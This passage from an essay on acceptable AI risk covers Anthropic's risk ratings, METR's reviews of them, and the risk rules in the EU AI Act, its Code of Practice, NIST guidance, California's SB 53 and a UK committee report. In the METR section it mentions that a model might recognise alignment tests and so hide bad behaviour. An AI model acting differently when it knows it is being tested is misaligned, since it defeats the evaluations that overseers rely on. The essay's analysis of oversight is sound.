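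Mowshowitz thinks the arguments never supported "very low". Anthropic's overall risk combines the risk from accidental misalignment with the risk that somebody deliberately trains a model to be misaligned, which Anthropic rates "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall risk must be at least "low". This objection is correct if "low" and "very low" are separate bands. If Anthropic uses "low" for anything small, including "very low", there is no contradiction, but then the change in August means less than it seems to. Mowshowitz is inclined to rate the risk "medium".

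### Uncertainty inside the rating or beside it

It is debatable whether greater uncertainty should change a risk rating, or whether Anthropic should have kept "very low" and said that it was less sure.

Under the formula of Ord and colleagues, doubt about an argument increases the risk that people should expect. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if Anthropic's arguments are sound and 1 in 1,000 if they aren't. At 99.9% confidence in the arguments, the overall chance is about 1.1 in 100,000. If the incidents reduce that confidence to 95%, the overall chance rises to about 6 in 100,000, even though the arguments still lead to 1 in 100,000. On this view, a higher rating accounts for the doubt, and it would be a mistake to call it extra caution. Including the doubt in the rating is also practical, because many people will read only the rating, and headline writers will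 soon drop the caveat from "very low, but we might be wrong."

The case for separating trust from remaining risk is that the same rating can call for different actions. Suppose two models each have an overall risk of 6 in 100,000. Excellent evidence supports that figure for the first model, while the second model's figure would be 1 in 100,000 if reviewers could be sure of the argument. Better safeguards are the obvious way to improve the first model. Research that raised confidence in the argument from 95% to 99.9% would cut the second model's estimate by about four-fifths, without any change to the model. A one-word rating doesn't show this difference, and a reader who compares February's rating with August's can't tell whether the models became more dangerous or Anthropic's evidence became weaker.

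Executives who see "low" and then add a safety margin because the evidence is uncertain may also count the same doubt twice.

The best solution is for a company to publish two estimates of the risk, one that includes doubt about its argument and one that assumes the argument is sound, along with how confident it is in the argument. Anthropic came fairly close to this in August by giving both ratings and the reason for the difference. But it didn't say how much less confident it had become, or how bad the risk would be if its arguments were wrong.

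### Whether the benefits justify the risk

Under its policy, Anthropic must rate the risk and also argue that the benefits are large enough to justify proceeding. According to Mowshowitz, the benefits listed in the August report include delaying the wide release of Mythos Preview, refusing to support mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, backing some safety laws, researching alignment and publishing information about risks. Anthropic concludes that its continued AI development passes a cost-benefit test.

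Most of these benefits come from having Anthropic among the leading AI companies, not from any particular model. They can justify deploying Model 2 inside the company only if Anthropic would lose its influence without it. Otherwise, the same list would justify deploying every model the company builds, however dangerous. The hospital's board would make the same mistake if it approved the scan reader because the hospital runs an excellent cancer ward.

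The argument also depends on an estimate of what would happen without Anthropic. The report acknowledges that the company speeds up AI development elsewhere, since competitors copy its models, use them in their own work and invest more when they see what is possible. Anthropic would have to subtract these effects from the benefits. Mowshowitz sees merit in several items on the list but points out that Anthropic can't judge the conclusion objectively. Asking Hermansson and Hansson's questions should reveal this conflict of interest.

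A cost-benefit test for the company as a whole does not show whether another precaution would be worth its cost. Under the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") standard, Anthropic would have to show that the cost of each safeguard it left out was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Its policy sets a weaker requirement, which is to describe the safeguards it has and publish goals for improving them.

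### When the risk is low but the evidence is weak

The nonprofit METR, which tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In March 2026, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible" (METR, 2026). But it thought Anthropic's alignment tests might have missed some bad behaviour, partly because the model could have recognised them as tests.

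METR disagreed more strongly in May, when it reviewed the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February report. The worry is that a model could automate research in fields such as weapons development or AI itself, and cause progress too fast for society to handle. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe "very low", based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion.

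The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if all 16 employees had said that the model couldn't replace them, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 17% of similar staff thinking that it could. With 15 answers, the figure is 18%, so the miscount makes little difference to the statistics. But it suggests that the company didn't check its evidence carefully. More seriously, Anthropic had considered full automation but overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could do all of it.

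METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed that the risk was very low because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a key field. Someone who believed the rating because of the survey would have been right for a poor reason.

### When the risk is low but an alarm may have gone off

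By November, METR disagreed on a different point. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's policy sets this threshold at the point where models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or where AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if model training normally became 9 times more effective in a year, it would instead become 81 times more effective.

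Anthropic judged in August that neither condition held. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 found the causes of 62.8% of a set of past technical problems at the company, up from 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85%. It also believed AI was speeding up its progress, but by less than a factor of two.

METR and Anthropic can agree about the risk while disagreeing about the threshold because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives. The danger that Anthropic worries about most is self-reinforcing progress that makes training between a thousand and ten billion times more effective within a year. The hospital might similarly decide to investigate its scan reader after any year with eight or more missed patients. Even if the true miss rate were still 1 in 200, this would happen by chance in about 13% of years. The hospital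 would then have to investigate, even though patients might be as safe as before.

The dispute still matters because crossing the threshold makes an external review compulsory if Anthropic withholds important information. The company also plans to have much stronger security and oversight by that point. But these duties depend on Anthropic's own conclusion, not METR's, that a model has crossed the threshold.

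Anthropic had also revised the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date that the August report describes. The new wording clarifies that a constant or slowing pace of progress doesn't count, even if the pace would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic says it wants to detect progress that will keep accelerating, which it has found difficult to define. That is a reasonable aim, and there is no evidence that it changed the wording to avoid crossing the threshold. Still, a company is less bound by a limit that it can redefine shortly before applying it. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to modify a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has crossed, and thinks companies should sometimes honour the threshold anyway, even when doing so hurts them.

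### What the reviewers could see and publish

The value of an outside review depends on what the reviewers saw and who could stop them from publishing. The terms of such reviews changed considerably within a few weeks.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic's feedback but didn't change its conclusions.

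A review on those terms can check whether the evidence that Anthropic describes supports its rating, but not whether Anthropic described the evidence correctly or left some out. Although Anthropic didn't use its veto, having one makes a published review weaker evidence, because the public might never have learned of a hostile review that the company blocked.

For its November review, METR had much more access, including to extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and say whether the missing material was important to the findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study published the same day, reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other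 AI developers move faster.

That reason is plausible, since faster progress elsewhere is one of the dangers under review. But readers can't examine the hidden evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement of it. Although METR had greater access, it writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine it.

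Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers comment on the evidence, the reasoning and ways to reduce the risk, but executives decide whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. METR's agreement that a risk is low therefore doesn't give Anthropic permission to impose it.

### The missing total

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argues more generally that company frameworks imply more confidence than anyone can justify and omit the total residual risk. A list of thresholds and safeguards can give readers the impression that a company has the danger under control, even though they never learn what chance of catastrophe it is willing to accept.

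Later versions of the policy address part of this. Anthropic no longer promises to keep its risks at acceptable levels whatever happens, and says it can't guarantee the safety of much more advanced models. Its reports must now assess the overall remaining risk, whereas the older policy mostly specified which safeguards a given capability required. But the assessment is still in words rather than numbers. In August, Anthropic rated all three of its main threats "low". If "low" meant a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 for each, the total would be about 3 in 1,000 a year, or 3% over a decade, not counting the risk from other companies. If it meant 1 in a million, the total over a decade would be about 1 in 33,000. Mowshowitz points out that cyberattacks aren't among the three threats, so even a numerical total would be incomplete.

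Anthropic gives numbers for part of one threat, the development of new biological weapons by well-resourced groups. As Mowshowitz reports them, each group has a 1% to 10% chance of trying, an attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of succeeding, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon is 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per group per decade. For ten groups, the range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range Anthropic cites. The top of that range is about 1 in 500 a year, for an event potentially far worse than COVID-19.

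That figure presumably covers the whole threat, not just the part that Anthropic's models add. Its range also spans a factor of 400, which is too wide to support a precise limit. But readers learn much more from it than from "low". They can see that the estimate depends heavily on how many groups might try, and they can dispute its inputs, several of which Mowshowitz argues are too small.

A stated total of the remaining risk would also leave out any risks the company doesn't know about. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons didn't run on some contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 until April 2026. The gap affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic found no sign of a catastrophe, but no executive had accepted the extra risk during those eleven months, because nobody responsible for doing so knew about it.

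## Trustworthiness and acceptable risk in AI law

A company can't rewrite a law the way Anthropic rewrote its own framework in February 2026. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of some AI systems to ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act is also meant to promote "trustworthy" AI, and some critics think the EU has confused trustworthiness with acceptable risk.

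### The charge against the EU

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, made this argument about the version of the Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021. They rely on several passages:

- In a 2020 policy paper, the Commission called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI" and promised an "ecosystem of trust".
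- The preamble to the 2021 proposal states that high-risk systems should undergo a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness".
- One of those requirements was that the residual risks of a high-risk system be acceptable.
- The proposal banned some uses of AI because their risks were "unacceptable".

Together, these passages imply that a system is trustworthy once an expert, usually one who works for the developer, has found its risks acceptable. The 2020 paper didn't mention acceptable risk. Laux and colleagues found the idea in guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. Those guidelines list seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including transparency and human oversight.

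An AI system can be trustworthy even when its risk is unacceptable, and the reverse is also possible. A scan reader that misses 1 urgent finding in 20, exactly as documented, meets its contract, but the risk is far too high. An unreliable tool for choosing teaching scans is untrustworthy but almost harmless.

However, none of the passages defines trustworthiness. They are also compatible with the weaker claim that a system can't be trustworthy unless its risk is acceptable. The final Act fits this weaker claim better, because the Act also requires other things of a high-risk system, such as adequate information for the organisations that use it.

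### Why compliance may not produce trust

Laux and colleagues also doubt that complying with the Act will make people trust AI more. In April 2022 they searched two databases for research on trust in public-sector AI and narrowed 541 papers to 71. Of these, 33 were mainly empirical, but only nine of those studied what affects citizens' trust in public institutions that use AI. None of the nine had participants from the EU.

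Studies of people's trust in algorithms and AI have had mixed results. In an American experiment, people trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones and were less willing to take a case to an algorithm, even though they thought it might be quicker and cheaper. In another study, people gave more weight to advice from algorithms than from human experts, and the algorithm's transparency made little difference. A Japanese study found that more people trusted an AI-assisted nursing care plan over one made without AI if they were told a human was still involved in the decision.

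Human involvement had some of the clearest support, but the trust it creates is easy to exploit. A hospital could pay a radiologist to approve one cleared scan every nine seconds. Patients might find this reassuring, although she would catch almost no errors. Openness can also reduce trust. When the British government began reporting to Parliament on laboratory animal use, the reports seem only to have made the public more suspicious of scientists.

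Laux and colleagues therefore want institutions to keep showing that they and their systems are trustworthy, through checks, communication and accountability. Most people can't assess the evidence themselves, so they need impartial intermediaries to do it. The Act gives this role to "notified bodies", organisations that assess whether some high-risk systems comply. Under the proposal, developers would pay these bodies and could apparently choose among them, so a lenient body might attract more customers than a strict one.

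The review is better evidence for doubting the Commission's promise than for any prediction, because it covers only the public sector and its database searches predate the wide use of chatbots. The Commission's premise is also questionable, because the survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that more people use AI regularly than are willing to trust it.

*The European Union’s Artificial Intelligence Act and trust* (Solaiman, 2025) discusses a related criticism, that the Act neglects the relationships on which trust depends. In healthcare, these include patients' relationships with clinicians and regulators. A patient who trusts her doctor may accept an AI system that reads her scans, even if she knows nothing about it. A conformity assessment cannot replace that relationship.

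### The best defence of the Act

A law can require acceptable risk without guaranteeing that anyone will trust the result. Safety rules for lifts, for example, protect passengers even if some people distrust lifts and take the stairs. If the AI Act works in the same way, people should judge it by how much harm it prevents, not by surveys of trust. *Beyond trustworthy AI* partly supports this reading. It notes that Article 1 promotes the uptake of "trustworthy" AI, but that the Act sets no explicit goal for human trust.

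Certification can also give people a reason to trust a system that they can't examine. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* treats the Act's risk management and certification as proxies for trustworthiness. High-risk systems carry the CE mark, which indicates that a product conforms to EU law, and regulators oversee the certification. The mark warrants trust only if it responds to the system's quality. If the scan reader kept its mark after an update made it miss 1 urgent finding in 20, the mark would be no better a reason to trust it than the attractive screens that persuaded the second hospital's director.

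Laux and colleagues object that the Act sharply divides systems into trustworthy and untrustworthy before they go on sale, although trustworthiness has to be maintained over time. But the final Act, like the 2021 proposal, also requires risk management throughout a system's life. Their question about who decides what is acceptable is harder to answer.

### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 contains the Act's rules on managing the risks of high-risk systems. The European Commission's online edition of *Article 9* gives the wording as of 27 July 2026. If the scan reader counts as high-risk, its vendor has to do the following:

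| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | The model may miss urgent findings, raise false alarms or do worse for patients with curved spines |
| Estimate and evaluate the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse | Missed findings cause a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000, and staff may use the model on children's scans it wasn't designed for |
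| Evaluate further risks that appear after the system goes on sale | The model misses more findings on new scanners |
| Reduce the risks through design, then through other controls, information and training | The vendor improves the model and warns hospitals about curved spines |
| Ensure that the residual risk is acceptable | The vendor judges each hazard and the system as a whole |

The last step needs both judgements because reducing one hazard can increase another. Suppose missed findings cause 0.5 deaths a year at the first hospital, and delays in the radiologists' queue cause 0.1. The vendor then makes the model flag more scans. Deaths from missed findings fall to 0.2, but the queue gets longer and delays now cause 0.5. Total deaths rise from 0.6 to 0.7 a year, even though the vendor has reduced the hazard it was working on.

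Article 9 requires developers to test a system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. This helps keep the test evidence separate from the decision about how much risk is acceptable, because developers can't choose a limit to suit the result. But the article contains no numbers. A vendor could set the limit at 1 miss in 130 or 1 in 50, and could require 95% confidence or 50%, provided it could defend its choice as appropriate to the system's purpose.

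Article 9 also requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" but doesn't specify who judges it. The developer has to run the process, so it makes the first judgement, although it profits from sales and bears none of the medical risk. It must consider whether the system is likely to harm children or, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups, but the article doesn't give those groups a right to refuse. The hospital's board can still set a stricter limit before it buys the model.

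### How far developers must reduce risk

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. The European Parliament preferred a standard based on what was reasonable. While negotiations continued, the legal scholars Fraser and Bello y Villarino compared the two approaches. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of their paper, they examined how other areas of law interpret "as far as possible" and used negligence law to work out what "reasonably acceptable" might mean. They concluded that Parliament's version better fitted the Act's aims of promoting trustworthy AI and keeping the burden on developers proportionate.

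Suppose 20 hospitals the size of the first one use the scan reader, and missed findings cause about 10 deaths a year in total. The vendor could prevent one of these deaths by spending £50 million a year on better training data. A duty to reduce risk "as far as possible", taken literally, would require this spending. Under a reasonableness standard, the vendor could object that £50 million is 25 times the usual value of preventing a death, and that second readers at all 20 hospitals would prevent five deaths a year for £2 million.

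A reasonableness standard lets developers argue that safety costs too much, and they know far more about those costs than regulators do. ALARP reduces this problem by putting the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also wanted regulators to give detailed guidance or take part in the judgement, with meaningful input from the people affected, because developers might otherwise interpret "reasonable" to suit themselves.

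The final text doesn't fully adopt either position. Developers must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through "adequate" design and development. Better training data is technically feasible even at £50 million, so the vendor would have to argue that an adequate design doesn't need it. Another paragraph of Article 9 limits the whole article to risks that developers can "reasonably" reduce or eliminate through design or by providing technical information. Read literally, this excludes any risk that nobody can reasonably reduce, although it may matter a great deal whether such a risk is acceptable. The gap may be small in practice, because a clear warning reduces most risks a little.

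*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes a framework, based on the Act's final text, for keeping precautions in proportion to the risk. Regulators and courts will still have to decide how much weight cost may carry. Medical device makers gain little from the Act's softer wording because EU medical device law still requires them to reduce risks "as far as possible". The AI Act allows them to combine the procedures under the two laws.

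These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The package became law in 2026 without changing the wording of Article 9. Under the proposed timetable, the hospital's vendor might not have to comply until August 2028.

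### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, including by recalling models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can show that they comply by using a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety chapter, drafted by groups whose chairs included Yoshua Bengio, covers the most capable models that pose "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm.

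A company that signs the Code promises to decide about each model in four steps:

1. It defines measurable tiers for each risk, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and why this method is adequate.
3. It applies these criteria with a safety margin.
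4. It proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the risks again, and if necessary restrict, withhold or recall the model.

The safety margin has to allow for errors in the assessment, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that fail. Suppose a tier begins at a score of 80% on a test of dangerous abilities, better prompting usually adds 10 points after release, and past tests have underestimated models by about 5 points. The company might then treat any model that scores 65% or more as having reached the tier.

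This is a sensible way to handle doubt, unless the testers have already raised the score to be cautious. The Code makes such double counting easier to detect because companies must describe their safety margins and explain how they scored their tests.

The company reports all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. Its report must include a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail, and an account of how the company decided to proceed. The conditions are especially useful because the AI Office can learn from them what evidence should reopen the decision. For example, if a company's argument depended on the model being unable to recognise tests, evidence that it could recognise them should reopen the decision.

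But the Code sets no common limit on risk, and companies may express their estimates in words such as "moderate", so two companies could follow every step and still accept very different chances of catastrophe. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks, and that their different methods, baselines and reporting formats make the results hard to compare.

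### Value judgements that look technical

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies also make value judgements that nobody requires them to identify as value judgements. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities, the model sometimes refused to help. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes at the task, assuming the model could have done it.

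Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 30 and fails at 30. Its score is 70% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures and 57% if the testers leave them out. If a tier that requires stronger safeguards starts at 65%, the model reaches it only when refusals count as successes. OpenAI made the cautious choice and disclosed it. The choice is also a judgment about which error would be worse, like those Douglas found in dioxin research, though a reader could easily take it for a technical detail.

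Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where such judgements are unavoidable. Companies would explain what they decided at each point, and the AI Office could compare and challenge their answers. The list wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable, but it would make it harder for a company to decide this unnoticed. However, a long list could also produce a lot of boilerplate that nobody reads.

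### Who is responsible inside the company

The Code also requires companies to divide up responsibility for risk. A company can presume that it has done enough if it follows this arrangement:

| Responsibility | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A committee of the board, or an independent body |
| Owning the risk, which means managing it day to day and responding to incidents | Executives who run the risky work, such as the head of research |
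| Supporting and monitoring, which includes assessing the risk | An executive who doesn't run the risky work, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assuring the board that the arrangements are adequate | The head of internal audit, for example, with outside help |

The European Commission considers this the part of the commitment that most needs clarification. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses the wording, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a checklist.

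The arrangement separates the people who assess a risk from those who gain most from taking it, which makes the assessment more credible. But the Code doesn't specify which of these people decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The risk owner manages the risk and may also be in charge of launching the product. A company could follow the arrangement and still leave the final decision to its chief executive.

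Outside evaluators provide a further check. Companies must give some of them free access to models on the market, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. These terms are better than those of METR's October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed. The evaluators' independence matters for the same reason that notified bodies' independence does. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents an AI Office workshop on the subject.

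Martino Lena notes that since August 2026 the AI Office can also demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. An outside body can therefore challenge both the company's evidence and its decision, even though the company wrote the acceptance criteria.

### Approaches outside the EU

The American standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It describes risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, and it doesn't prescribe how much risk to tolerate. That depends on the organisation, its industry and any laws that apply. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* contrasts this voluntary guidance with the EU's binding duties. NIST's approach avoids presenting a value judgement as a technical standard, but a hospital could follow it perfectly and still tolerate far too much risk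 to its patients. The definition also refers to the organisation's readiness to bear risk, although patients bear much of the risk from an AI system that reads scans.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets the most advanced AI companies design their own risk management, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it and empowers government bodies to check their claims (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026, *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment). Legislators chose this approach because acting too early could entrench bad rules, while waiting could expose people to serious harm. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

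In this approach, "trust" means letting companies act before anyone has fully checked their claims, so the approach depends on how well those claims are checked. Singer and colleagues think California needs more capacity to evaluate models and should ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Even perfect verification would show only whether a company's claims are true. The state can penalise a company for breaking the law, but the company doesn't need approval to release a model. If it truthfully disclosed a risk that most Californians would reject, the disclosure alone wouldn't stop the release, though it might persuade legislators to act.

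The UK has no law specifically on the safety of the most advanced AI. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements. These include no defined harms or acceptable risks, no independent verification of safety claims, and no powers to obtain access to models or stop their release.

The committee is right to list the first two problems separately, because fixing one wouldn't fix the other. If Parliament limited the yearly chance of catastrophe but nobody could check developers' estimates, a company could meet the limit on paper. Without a limit, each company would still decide how much danger the public should face, even if independent experts verified every estimate. The committee concludes that a government accountable to Parliament, informed by research, must ultimately decide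 which risks society should accept.

On trust, however, the committee assumes much the same as the Commission did in 2020. It argues that AI won't spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that greater trust will depend on managing the risks. Better risk management would give people better reasons to trust AI, but the research that Laux and colleagues reviewed gives little assurance that people would respond to those reasons.

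| Approach | Who supplies the evidence | Who sets the standard | Who can overrule the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | The developer, with a notified body for some systems | The developer, within the Act's requirements | National market authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer and outside evaluators | The developer, which must justify its criteria | The Commission |
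| NIST framework | The organisation that uses it | That organisation, subject to other laws | Nobody, under the framework itself |
| SB 53 | The developer, with government checks | The developer | Nobody before release, though the state can penalise violations |
| Commons committee's proposals | Developers and independent verifiers | The government, accountable to Parliament | The government, if Parliament grants the power |

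The last column matters most when the developer and an outside body disagree. The UK's AI Security Institute can test models, but it isn't a regulator. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when the institute's assessment differs from the company's. A company could release a model that the institute had concluded was too dangerous to release.
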